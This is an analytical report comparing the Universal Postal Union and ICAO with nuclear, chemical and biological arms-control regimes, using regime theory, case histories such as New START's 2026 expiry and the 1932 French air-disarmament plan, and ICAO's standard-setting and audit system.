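# Conditions for international cooperation on high-stakes technologies: aviation and postal regimes compared with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

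## What is an international regime, and when does it count as a success?

An international regime is a set of shared principles, rules and procedures by which states govern one area of their relations, with or without a formal organisation to run it. Examples include the rules for exchanging mail across borders, the rules for civil air navigation, and the treaty and inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons. Almost every state takes part in the mail and aviation regimes, including states at war with each other, such as Russia and Ukraine.

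Agreements to limit weapons have a more mixed record. They are rarer and harder for governments to check, and some lapse. The postal union dates from 1874 and has outlasted two world wars. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 after fifteen years. According to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, its expiry left the two countries without a treaty limit on their strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

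### Principles, norms, rules and procedures

Most scholars start from the definition in Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), in which a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which its members' expectations converge. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions for states. Decision-making procedures are how members make and carry out collective choices.

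The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has all four. The principle is that the world grows more dangerous as more states acquire nuclear weapons. The norm is a bargain in which states without the weapons do not acquire them and states with them pursue disarmament. One rule requires members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. The main procedure is a review conference every five years, where members try to agree on a final document by consensus.

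The distinction between the parts matters because, as Krasner argues, members can change rules and procedures while the regime stays the same, whereas new principles and norms make a different regime. A regime can also weaken when practice drifts away from the rules. Krasner's example is the old regime that protects diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats and governments that bug embassies weaken it, but by acting in secret they tacitly admit that the norm still stands. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself. The same test is useful for arms control, where a state that hides a violation does less damage to the regime than one that announces it no longer accepts the obligation.

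A regime is also more than a single deal. States may observe a limit for a while because it happens to suit all of them, as when the armies in the Korean War refrained from bombing each other's sanctuaries. The political scientist Robert Jervis did not count that as a regime, because the restraint lasted only as long as short-term calculation favored it. In *Security regimes*, Jervis (1982) also concluded that US–Soviet relations at the time were not a regime, because their rules merely reflected the power and interests of the two sides. By that standard New START is a doubtful case, perhaps better described as one agreement within a longer American and Russian practice of arms control. But it did have detailed rules and standing procedures, and it is too informative to leave out.

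Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, object to Krasner's definition because principles are hard to distinguish from norms, and norms from rules, and because scholars who look for "implicit" regimes tend to find them everywhere. Their example is the supposed oil regime of 1945 to 1970, which they explain by the market position of a few large companies, national regulation and occasional American intervention. They discuss a narrower definition of a regime as a multilateral agreement that aims to regulate what states do in one area. This disagreement matters less for mail, aviation and weapons than for oil, because states have written treaties in all three of those fields.

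### Why states make them

No higher authority can force states to keep their promises. States could still make deals one at a time, as needs arose, so a theory of regimes has to explain why they put effort into building a lasting framework first.

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, uses economics to explain why governments want regimes. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that parties whose actions affect one another can bargain their way to an efficient result under three conditions: the law settles who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining takes no time, money or effort. If governments met these conditions, they could rely on one-off deals and would not need regimes. They meet none of them, and a regime partly makes up for this. Its rules set out, at least roughly, who owes what to whom. Members learn what the others are doing from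 its reports and meetings, and its standing procedures make each further agreement easier to reach.

The saving on bargaining alone can be large. The postal union has 192 members, which would need 18,336 treaties if every pair negotiated its own.

Keohane compares regimes to contracts rather than to governments. States often change, bend or break the rules, nothing enforces them automatically, and a member can always leave. His theory requires enough common interest for every essential member to gain, though the gains need not be equal. Powerful states shape the terms, weak states may join because staying out is worse, and outsiders may lose.

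Some scholars doubt that regimes have any effect. Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, held that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" once bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so that power and interest are the real explanation. The end of New START looks much like what she described. The postal union seems to fit her account less well, since it survived the fall of several of the empires that founded it, although Strange could reply that no government's interest in exchanging mail ever changed much.

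### Functional regimes and security regimes

A functional regime runs a shared technical service or network, such as mail or air navigation. The label recalls functionalism, the theory that technical cooperation across borders spreads and gradually wears down sovereignty, but using it here doesn't assume the theory is true. In a security regime, states restrain their military competition or the spread of weapons.

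Jervis argues that security regimes are harder to establish than economic ones because many security concerns are competitive by nature, mistakes have severe consequences, and states have trouble knowing how much security they have or need. Krasner adds that a regime cannot help where states care only about the difference between their own power and a rival's, because no outcome is better for both. Most military relations are less extreme than that. Jervis's example of a security regime that worked is the Concert of Europe, the arrangement among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars, in which each held back because it expected the others to do the same. Jervis expected such regimes only where states accept the status quo, war would do great harm, and effects spill over substantially into other fields.

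Two functional regimes and four security regimes supply the main cases.

| Regime | Kind | Began | Members | What it regulates | Who checks | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | Functional | 1874 | 192 | Exchange of international mail and payment for delivering it | Postal services keep accounts with one another; no inspectorate | Operating |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Functional | Convention of 1944, in force 1947 | 193 | Technical and safety standards for international civil flight | ICAO audits national authorities; states also check foreign airlines | Operating |
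| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Security | In force 1970 | 191 | Spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states without nuclear weapons; no body verifies disarmament | In force, under strain |
| New START | Security | In force 2011 | 2 | Numbers of US and Russian strategic warheads and launchers | The two parties, by inspection, data exchange and satellite | Expired February 2026 |
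| Chemical Weapons Convention | Security | In force 1997 | 193 | Ban on chemical weapons and destruction of stocks | Inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Security | In force 1975 | Nearly 190 | Ban on biological and toxin weapons | No inspectorate; members exchange information about their own activities | In force, without a verification system |

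Three of the four security regimes have about as many members as the postal regime, so membership does not separate service regimes from security regimes. The two kinds differ in who checks compliance and in how well the regime is faring, as the columns further to the right in the table show.

New START had the most intrusive checks of the nuclear agreements discussed here. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) notes, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and halted its data exchanges. The treaty's checks had therefore largely ended some years before its limits expired.

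Nothing comparable has replaced it. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed that nuclear war must never be fought. They pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In Krasner's terms, the three powers share a principle but have no new rules or procedures.

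### Four measures of success

People who call a regime successful may mean quite different things. Four measures are worth keeping apart.

Membership, the number of states that have joined a regime, is the easiest measure of success to apply and probably the least informative. A regime with many members can still be what Levy, Young and Zürn (1994), in *The Study of International Regimes*, call a "dead letter" regime, which has explicit rules around which expectations have not converged.

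Compliance is the degree to which members keep the rules. Haggard and Simmons treat it as the measure of a regime's strength, particularly when a rule conflicts with a member's short-term interest. Compliance in such cases is much stronger evidence of a regime's strength than compliance with a rule the state would have followed anyway.

Depth takes up exactly this point. It is how far an agreement makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. If a treaty obliges its members only to do what they already planned, compliance will be perfect and depth will be zero. (How much of the good compliance record of treaties in general comes from shallow treaties is a matter of dispute.)

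The last measure is whether the problem that led states to create the regime has shrunk. This is the result everyone cares about, and the hardest to establish. Governments usually address a serious problem in several ways at once, so a regime that seems to be working may, in the words of Levy and colleagues, be "only an irrelevant side show". The right comparison is with a world that never had the regime, which nobody can observe. Levy and colleagues give the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty. Its members made slow progress over twenty years against trade barriers other than tariffs. That looks like failure, but it may not be if trade would have been more restricted without any agreement.

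New START shows how far the measures can diverge. It had only two members, but they own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Compliance with its central limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers per side was good. The US State Department found Russia in breach of other requirements after Russia suspended its participation, but saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. It thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

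Depth is harder to judge because some of the cuts might have happened without the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists records significant reductions in both forces over the treaty's life, but attributes them to both the treaty and each side's own modernisation plans. On the arms race, the Federation estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every warhead its missiles and bombers can carry. It considers a build-up on that scale highly unlikely, so the doubling is an upper bound on the increase the treaty prevented.

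The NPT has the opposite profile, with 191 parties but a mixed record. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits it with a central role in preventing proliferation but finds progress on disarmament far more difficult. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme as the final obstacle to agreement. The treaty's legal obligations nevertheless remain in force. One could fairly call the regime successful at slowing the spread of nuclear weapons but disappointing at eliminating them.

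### The puzzle, stated fairly

States cooperate over aviation even though much is at stake. Hundreds of people can die when two crews misunderstand each other or a maintenance rule fails, and a state that opens its airspace lets foreign aircraft fly over its cities. Even the post sometimes carries bombs and contraband.

Some security agreements also succeed. The Concert of Europe restrained the great powers for a time. The United States destroyed the last declared national stockpile of chemical weapons in 2023 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia roughly kept to New START's limits through almost four years of full-scale war between Russia and Ukraine, even as the United States armed Ukraine.

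Much cooperation outside the security field goes badly. Levy and colleagues observe that few fisheries regimes have preserved the stocks they cover, and they suspect one reason is that most fishing happens far out at sea, where nobody is watching. This is a reason to doubt that weapons regimes struggle because they concern security. They may struggle for reasons that some civilian regimes share.

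Comparing mail and aviation with a lapsed arms treaty also exaggerates the gap, because mail and aviation are among the most successful regimes anywhere. Their success is easy to see, since letters arrive and planes land every day, whereas the success of a security regime consists largely of wars and weapons programmes that did not happen. Some gap remains after correcting for these problems. The same governments maintain routine, durable, nearly universal cooperation on mail and flight but only occasionally manage it on weapons.

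Scholars and practitioners have offered at least six explanations:

- Incentives to cheat may differ, because in a coordination problem each state wants to do what the others do, while in a collaboration problem each gains by cheating as long as the others comply.
- Inspection may cost more in the military field, because monitoring thorough enough to catch a violation can also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.
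- The technology itself may decide the matter, depending on how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and industry rely on it.
- Expert management may help, as in the regional seas agreements that the political scientist Peter Haas studied, where most of the successes had a capable community of marine scientists whom politicians respected.
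- Low salience, meaning little attention from political leaders and the public, may leave officials free to compromise without anyone accusing them of weakness.
- Institutional design may matter most, including whether members can shut a rule-breaker out of a shared network, how they amend the rules, and whether the agreement has an expiry date.

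## How does the postal union keep mail moving between states that distrust each other?

Governments need little trust in one another to exchange mail. A post office that sends a letter abroad relies on the countries along the way to forward it and on the destination country to deliver it, and all of them want the same service in return. Money has always been the hard part. The Universal Postal Union (UPU) began with a simple rule about who keeps the postage, and its members have spent much of the time since arguing about what should replace it.

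### One letter, before and after 1874

In the 17th and 18th centuries, governments arranged most foreign mail through treaties between two countries. By the 19th century, according to the UPU, this system had become so complicated that it held back trade. In 1863 the US Postmaster General, Montgomery Blair, called delegates from 15 European and American countries to Paris, where they agreed on general principles but not on a treaty.

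Heinrich von Stephan, a senior postal official of the North German Confederation, drew up the plan that succeeded. According to Linn's Stamp News' *Postal Updates*, he proposed one postal territory with uniform rates by weight, in which only one post would collect the charge for each item. Until then, every country that handled an item had collected its own charge. The Swiss government convened a conference in Bern on 15 September 1874, and the delegates signed the Treaty of Bern less than four weeks later.

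"The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* gives the full English text. It has three central provisions:

- The members form a single postal territory for exchanging letters, postcards, printed papers, commercial documents and samples.
- Every post may send mail across any other member's territory, by the fastest route available, for a fixed fee by weight.
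- Each post keeps all the postage it collects.

Before the treaty, a 15-gram letter from Berlin to Madrid by way of France had no single price. Germany, France and Spain each charged for their part of the journey under bilateral agreements, so the total could vary by route. Under the treaty, the sender paid one rate of 25 centimes (a quarter of a franc), which a country could temporarily set anywhere between 20 and 32. Germany kept all of this but owed France a transit fee of at most 4 francs per kilogram, the rate for crossing more than 750 kilometres of one country. For this letter the fee came to at most 6 centimes, which left Germany with at least 19. Spain received nothing for delivering the letter but kept all the postage on the reply.

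Postal services calculated what they owed each other for transit mail without recording each letter. They weighed the mail for two weeks and based their accounts on the result until one of them asked for a new count.

Older postal agreements still applied to mail sent outside the union. A letter to a non-member cost the union rate plus whatever the agreement with that country required, so non-members had a good reason to join. Membership grew so fast that in 1878 the General Postal Union was renamed the Universal Postal Union.

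Suspicious governments also gave up rather little by joining. They kept their domestic postal laws and could refuse printed matter that broke their rules on publication. They could send mail through a neighbour in closed bags. Disputes went to arbitrators from members with no interest in the case, and after the first three years any country could leave on a year's notice. The central office was in Switzerland, a small neutral state that was building a foreign policy on hosting international organisations, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The story of the Universal Postal Union* (2024). The 1874 treaty covered goods only as samples of up to 250 grams, so the museum overstates the union's early effect on parcels when it says the union made it instantly possible to send letters, postcards and parcels across borders. Trade in goods came into the system later and has caused most of the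 recent trouble.

### Terminal dues

Free delivery of foreign mail is fair if the flows roughly balance. Letters often did balance because people reply to them, but magazines and small goods don't prompt replies. Posts that received much more than they sent were delivering the surplus at their own expense, and in 1969 the members agreed to introduce terminal dues, which the sending post pays to the delivering post.

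Suppose country A sends country B 1,000 tonnes of mail a year and receives 400 tonnes back. At 5 francs per kilogram, A owes B 5 million francs and B owes A 2 million, so A pays a net 3 million. If the members raise the rate to 6 francs, A's net payment rises to 3.6 million. As long as the volumes stay the same, the higher rate only transfers 600,000 francs from A to B. Both countries would still much rather exchange mail than not.

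Members can therefore quarrel bitterly over terminal dues without threatening the union's purpose. Setting up a common system is a coordination problem, while the rate of terminal dues determines how members divide the gains. Any rate that leaves both sides better off than they would be without exchanging mail could work, but each government prefers the one that suits its own balance of mail.

### The American threat to leave

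By the 2010s the main dispute was over small packets from China. The union's rates depended partly on a country's level of development, and China paid less than rich countries. A Chinese online seller could often send a packet to an American customer for less than an American seller paid to send the same item domestically. The US Postal Service lost money on this mail, and American retailers complained that it was subsidising their competitors. The Trump administration wanted the right to set its own delivery charges, which postal officials call self-declared rates.

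On 17 October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the union, the same notice period as in the 1874 treaty. It offered to stay if the members let it set its own rates.

Leaving the union would have been awkward for the United States. Other members would no longer have been bound to deliver its mail on common terms, and the Postal Service would have had to negotiate separate agreements with foreign posts, much as governments did before 1874. It also risked losing access to shared systems for tracking and customs data. Election officials worried about ballots from soldiers and other voters abroad. The remaining members stood to lose settled terms for sending mail to one of the world's largest markets, and the United States could have charged them more anyway once it was outside the union.

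The members met in Geneva in September 2019, about three weeks before the deadline. They voted down a proposal to let every country set its own rates at once, then agreed on a compromise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter mail a year, including the United States, could set their own rates for small packets from July 2020. Others could follow in stages from 2021. A ceiling tied to domestic postage limited the new rates. The United States agreed to pay the union about 40 million dollars over five years and withdrew its notice.

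The United States got most of what it wanted by threatening to leave. That fits Susan Strange's view that bargaining power decides the terms of a regime. But the United States used that power to get a better price inside the network, and it would have had little reason to accept a ceiling on rates and a bill if it had been indifferent to membership.

### The parcel shock of 2025

On 30 July 2025 President Trump signed an order suspending from 29 August the de minimis exemption, which let imports worth up to 800 dollars enter duty-free. A version of the exemption had existed since 1938. According to Fortune's *Trump’s closure of the de minimis tariff loophole sent postal traffic* (2025), the administration argued that foreign businesses were using it to evade tariffs and criminals to bring in drugs.

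Charging duty on small parcels does not in itself stop the mail. More than 40 countries, including China, India and Brazil, already had no duty-free threshold, according to a presentation in UPU's *De Minimis trends and their implications for the postal network* (2025). The American order did so much damage because it also changed who paid the duty and when. The carrier bringing in the mail, usually an airline, or a company approved by US customs now had to pay before the parcel arrived. The order also required a customs bond and detailed data on every package. Posts and airlines had thirty days to prepare.

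Airlines do not normally collect customs duties and did not want to start. In late August, nearly all the carriers that the union consulted wanted to refuse all mail for the United States, and on 9 September about a third were still refusing it. Most of the rest took only documents and gifts. Foreign postal services also had no connection to the approved companies.

The UPU (2025) reported that postal traffic to the United States was 81 per cent lower on Friday 29 August than on the previous Friday, and that 88 postal operators had suspended some or all of their services. On 3 October traffic was still 70.7 per cent below its level in the week before the change, according to the UPU. The later figure matters because a comparison of two days could mislead, particularly if senders had rushed to beat the deadline.

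The disruption also spread beyond the parcels that the order covered. In the union's survey of its members, nearly a third of the affected postal operators said they had stopped all items, although documents and gifts worth up to 100 dollars remained exempt. About two thirds reported disruption to transit mail, the items from other countries that they would normally have passed on. For a while, freedom of transit did not work in practice on the route to the United States.

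The union responded with software, starting with a calculator, ready on 5 September, that a post could connect to its own counter system. A clerk enters the parcel's details, the calculator works out the American duty, and the sender pays it with the postage. The calculator helped only posts with suitable counter systems, and it did not send the duty to US customs. In October the union expanded its Customs Declaration System, which 176 postal operators already used, so that a post could also send the data ahead and pass on the duty through an approved company.

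Adoption was slow at first. FreightWaves' *De minimis light?* reported that around the time of the October release, only a few postal operators, including Germany's and Australia's, had resumed service.

By 2026 the near-stoppage was over. UPU's *Readying the network for a regulatory overhaul* (2026) places it in the weeks before the union and other providers got the first duty-paid systems working. There is no sign, however, that the old pattern of traffic has returned. Arete News' *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes* (2026) reports the union's worldwide figures for the twelve months to July 2026. Volume on a typical route fell by 9.8 per cent, while total recorded shipments rose by 21.1 per cent. This could happen if a few busy routes grew a lot and most others shrank. The figures cover the whole network, so they cannot show how far the American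 route has recovered.

The American order does not explain all of the sector's weakness. Postal revenue, adjusted for inflation and price differences between countries, had already fallen from 606 billion dollars in 2021 to 563.4 billion in 2024, according to Post & Parcel's *UPU* (2026).

The union could do nothing about the order, because customs policy belongs to each government. The 2019 dispute was about terminal dues, which the members set, so they could vote and bargain until they had a deal. At the union's congress in Dubai in September 2025, PostEurop, the association of European posts, began its statement by accepting that states have a sovereign right to decide on tariffs and customs procedures, even though almost all its 53 members had suspended at least part of their service to the United States. The union's director general had written to the US Secretary of State before the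 change took effect, offering to help limit the disruption, but the order went ahead on schedule. So a government can stop most of the mail coming into its country while remaining a member in good standing, and a count of broken postal rules would not include the episode.

Other governments are moving the same way. On 1 July 2026 the European Union introduced a duty of 3 euros per item on low-value imports, with slightly different procedures in each of its 27 countries. Jean-Paul Forceville, who chairs the postal union's Postal Operations Council for France, said the era of simplified customs treatment "is now coming to an end". Postal services may have to pay duties upfront that they cannot recover if a parcel is returned, and they face penalties for bad data. They are also signing bilateral agreements to share customs data, a small step back towards the arrangements that the Treaty of Bern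 replaced.

Members have not given up on the union despite this. The UPU reported that they kept its raised budget ceiling for 2026 to 2029 at the Dubai congress, when the postal route to the United States was still mostly closed and much of the UN system was under financial strain.

### War, and the politics of membership

In both world wars, enemy countries largely stopped exchanging mail directly. Some letters still travelled through neutral countries, usually after a censor had read them. The union kept operating in Bern, although its members had to postpone the congress planned for Madrid in 1914 until 1920.

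More recent conflicts look similar. Ukraine's post stopped exchanging mail with Russia after the invasion of February 2022, but both countries stayed in the union. Ukraine's links with the rest of the world mattered more to it, and José Anson, the union's economist, says in UPU's *Union Postale* (2025) that the Ukrainian post kept export routes open for thousands of tiny businesses during the war. Pakistan suspended mail exchange with India for about three months in 2019, and India stopped accepting mail from Pakistan in May 2025. Each side's postal links with other countries usually survive a war. A government that stops exchanging mail with an enemy gives up only that route, whereas leaving the union would put all its routes at risk.

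Wars also disrupt mail for countries that are not fighting. The UPU (2026) found that worldwide volumes in March 2026 were 7 per cent lower than a year earlier, with a steeper fall on routes to the Arab region after conflict there.

Membership has had a political use for almost as long as the union has existed, because joining looks like recognition as a state. In 1934 J. L. Mott applied on behalf of a self-proclaimed "Principality of Atlantis". Governments have also fought over membership. In 1972 the union recognised the People's Republic of China as China's only representative, which shut out Taiwan. At the 2025 congress in Dubai, an official of Syria's postal service said her country had "regained its place on the international stage" after sanctions were lifted.

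The harshest case was South Africa, which the union's members expelled in 1979 over apartheid and readmitted only in 1994. The South African government lost its seat and vote, but foreign postal services kept exchanging mail with the country throughout.

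## Why did aircraft get a strong safety regime but no disarmament regime?

In the 1930s many governments thought that a country with many airliners threatened its neighbours, because its crews could load them with bombs. Mail vans posed no such threat. Governments therefore tried to cooperate on disarmament in aviation as well as on safety. The attempt to take bombers and large airliners out of national hands failed in the 1930s, while the attempt to keep civil flying safe took its present form in 1944 and has lasted. Both dealt with the same machines, so the technology alone can't explain why only one succeeded, although the years and the world war between them complicate the comparison.

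### The airliner as a spare bomber

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes the theory behind the speech, which was that a surprise attack by hundreds or thousands of bombers would kill so many civilians that a government would have to surrender within days or weeks. In the same speech Baldwin spoke favourably, but without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

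The second half of that idea came from the worry that a country without an air force could still attack with its airliners. The airpower writer P.R.C. Groves had pointed this out as early as 1922, and had noted that Britain had fewer airliners than its Continental rivals.

Cutting the number of bombers increased the worry that airliners could be used as bombers, because airliners would then make up a larger share of each country's potential bombing force. Suppose country A has 500 bombers and 50 large airliners, while country B has 500 bombers and 200 large airliners. B has 700 usable aircraft to A's 550, a lead of about a quarter. If both scrap their bombers, B has four times as many usable aircraft as A.

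### What France proposed

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. André Tardieu, the French war minister, had a plan ready before the general debate began. The text of the French Delegation (1932) sorted aircraft by their weight when empty and left the actual limits for experts to fill in:

- Private owners and national airlines could keep light civil aircraft.
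- Only an international service under the League could operate heavy civil aircraft, and the League could requisition them at any time.
- States would hand their heaviest bombers to an international air force.
- They could keep medium-weight military aircraft if they agreed to lend them to the League against an aggressor and to let it inspect them permanently.
- They could keep light military aircraft without conditions.

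A state under illegal air attack could use everything it had, as soon as it notified the League.

In April the French explained how the airline side would work. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) describes "International Air Transport Unions", each with an assembly, a council and a managing committee. The unions would own the large aircraft or pass them to international operating companies, and members would share out the pilots' jobs and the orders for new aircraft. The French conceded that a weight limit might not be enough to keep national aircraft harmless, and that a limit on engine power might also be needed.

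The memorandum also said that the scheme left the essential rights of states untouched and that its difficulties were easy to overcome. This was optimistic, because the airfields would have remained national property. On any given night, many of the League's airliners would have been on the territory of the governments they were supposed to restrain. If one of those governments had decided to start a war, only its own promise would have stopped it from seizing the aircraft.

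British supporters of the idea tried to close this gap. Holman describes a 1934 plan by Philip Noel Baker, who had assisted the conference's president, for a League force of about a thousand fighters. Its bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no powerful government could seize them. The force would watch for signs that anyone was converting airliners and, if necessary, shoot the converted aircraft down. Noel Baker put the cost at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on air forces. Another scheme would have given one company, World Airways, every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the participating countries. The company would have sold shares to the public through post offices, without insurance against war losses, so that ordinary people would lose money if war broke out anywhere.

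Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, places these plans in a longer history of British and American internationalists hoping to secure peace with the machines that threatened it. The chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), from the same book, argues that the plans reflected British enthusiasm for flying and confidence in British technology, as well as fear of bombing and of German aviation.

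### Why the plan failed

The United States opposed international control of aviation from early on. In February 1933 its delegate, Hugh Gibson, argued that the country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable there, according to the newspaper report *Regulation of Aviation*. On 3 April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly declared international control unacceptable outside Europe, as the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, later told Parliament (Hansard, 1934).

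That need not have stopped a European agreement. The French memorandum allowed for separate regional groups, and a reader's letter in The Spectator in 1935 named ten governments, among them France, Spain, Poland and Sweden, that had been willing to accept a sound plan in return for complete air disarmament. But Britain was lukewarm. Its delegate Anthony Eden spoke for international control in 1933, but according to Hansard (1935) he later said the government's proposals concerned only "supervision or international control", not internationalisation. Hansard (1933) records Baldwin's condition that control must not hamper the fullest development of aviation. Britain also wanted to keep bombing rebels in its empire, which it called police bombing.

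France's seriousness is also open to doubt. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes Louis Aubert, one of the plan's designers, who privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal" and thought the proposal "real as a tactic". Britain ignored the plan. Davies nevertheless argues that France made more concessions over the whole conference than any other great power. The French had some reason to ask for guarantees first, since Britain and the United States had promised in 1919 to defend France against Germany but did not put the promise into effect.

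Germany had the opposite complaint. The Treaty of Versailles had abolished its air force on the grounds that military aviation was aggressive, so the German delegation asked the conference's Air Commission to class all military aviation as offensive and subject to abolition or international control. The commission rejected the motion by 22 votes to 7, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). Internationalising only the airlines would have taken away Germany's large civil fleet while France kept an air force.

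The aviation talks had already stalled over disagreements among the other powers when Germany left the disarmament conference for good on 14 October 1933. The Air Commission had held its last meeting almost seven months earlier, on 17 March, as an air minister confirmed in Hansard (1936). Hitler had been chancellor since January, which probably made governments less willing to give up aircraft.

Each part of the bargain also depended on another. Simon told Parliament that governments generally accepted they could not abolish military aviation without effective measures against the misuse of civil aviation. Under the French plan those measures required an international force, and the force required compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of an aggressor. No government wanted to take the first step alone. Governments might have agreed more easily on one item, such as a ban on the heaviest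 bombers, but that would not have solved the airliner problem Groves had described.

### Chicago, 1944

Governments considered international ownership once more during the war. Delegates from 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. New Zealand, with Australian support, proposed a single world airline that all the participating countries would own and staff, according to ATAG's *A global airline and the visionary spirit behind the Chicago Convention*. The conference did not adopt the proposal.

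The decisive argument was commercial. *Wings for Peace* (Zaidi 2021) shows that internationalist plans on both sides of the Atlantic also protected national business interests. British planners wanted a powerful international body that could hold back American airlines. Most American planners wanted as little regulation as possible, which suited the United States because it was best placed to expand.

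They argued in terms of five "freedoms of the air", which are easiest to follow with an American airline flying from New York to Paris by way of London:

1. It may cross British territory without landing.
2. It may land in London for fuel or repairs.
3. It may carry passengers from New York to London.
4. It may carry passengers from London back to New York.
5. It may pick up passengers in London and take them on to Paris.

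Many states accepted the first two freedoms of the air in a separate transit agreement. The fifth was the hardest to accept, because every passenger an American airline picks up in London is one that a British or French airline might have carried. Only 15 nations at Chicago accepted an agreement covering all five. The United States withdrew from it in July 1946. According to the newspaper report *Chicago Air Agreement*, the State Department's reason was that it could not rely on the agreement to establish routes for American airlines.

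Governments traded routes in pairs instead. The Chicago conference had recommended a standard form for such deals, and by the end of 1945 the United States had signed nine, the American Historical Association reports. In the 1946 Bermuda Agreement with the United States, Britain accepted the three freedoms that the conference had left unsettled, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Two governments can weigh one route against another until both are satisfied, which is much harder for fifty to do at once. The dispute resembles the postal union's over terminal dues, except that aviation never had a common rate to argue about.

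Safety rules were easier to agree on because an airline gains little from a radio procedure that foreign controllers don't understand. The conference put the rules in the Chicago Convention, which also created ICAO.

The convention also avoided the question that had defeated the League. It applies only to civil aircraft, which excludes any aircraft in military, customs or police service. The exemption depends on an aircraft's use rather than its design, so the same type of transport plane is covered when it carries tourists and exempt when it carries troops. This works well enough for safety rules but would have been useless for disarmament, because an airliner leaves the regime when a government loads it with bombs, which is when neighbouring countries most need protection. Even with this exemption, the Soviet Union did not attend the Chicago conference and did not join until 1970.

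### How ICAO makes a rule

The convention itself has few technical details. Those are in its annexes, which ICAO can change without a new treaty. The procedure, under the articles in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) and later working practice, goes roughly like this:

1. A state, an industry body or ICAO's own staff proposes a change, and a panel of specialists drafts it.
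2. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts, reviews the draft and asks all members for comments.
3. ICAO's Council, on which 36 states sit, votes on the final text. A standard needs two thirds of the Council, or 24 votes.
4. Members then have at least three months to object. The standard takes effect unless a majority of them, now 97, register disapproval.
5. Each state writes the standard into its own law or reports that it will not.

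States that do not object are counted as consenting, so a few unwilling governments cannot easily block a standard. They can still decline to follow it, but Article 38 requires a state that finds a standard impracticable, or keeps a different rule, to notify ICAO of the difference. The deadline is sixty days for an amendment to an existing standard.

In November 2006, for example, ICAO raised the upper age limit for airline captains on international flights from 60 to 65, if a younger pilot was also in the cockpit. The United States kept its limit of 60, but Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's pilot licences if the licences meet ICAO's minimum standards. Foreign captains aged 62 could therefore fly into New York while American captains of the same age could not. In December 2007 Congress raised the American limit to 65.

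A state can opt out of a stricter ICAO standard by filing a difference. But if it licenses pilots below the ICAO minimum, it loses its claim to have those licences recognised elsewhere, and other governments may turn its aircraft away. The rules are therefore stronger than the right to file a difference suggests, at least for a state whose airlines want to fly abroad. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) identifies this standard-setting function as the part of ICAO's work relevant to AI.

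### Audits and access to markets

For decades ICAO had little idea whether members followed the standards they had not opted out of. It began mandatory audits in 1999. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking whether each state has the necessary laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots, certifying airlines and investigating accidents.

The resulting score, called effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. The world average in the mid-2020s was close to 70 per cent, so the typical government still failed to meet close to a third of the requirements a generation after the audits began. If auditors find an immediate danger that the state has not corrected, ICAO can also publish a "significant safety concern", which other governments and insurers notice at once.

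Flying is still very safe. ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, about one for every 390,000 departures. The rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. Deaths rose from 72 to 296, but 179 of the 2024 deaths came from a single crash in South Korea, which had scored near the top of ICAO's audits. Annual death counts depend so heavily on one or two crashes that they are a poor measure of whether the regime is improving.

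It is hard to establish whether the audits themselves save lives. States with high scores tend to be safer places to fly, but they also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports. Accident rates were already falling before the audits began in 1999, helped by more reliable engines and by devices that warn pilots of high ground. ICAO also audits its members routinely, so there is no good comparison group of unaudited states. The audits seem to get governments to pass laws and hire inspectors, which probably prevents some accidents.

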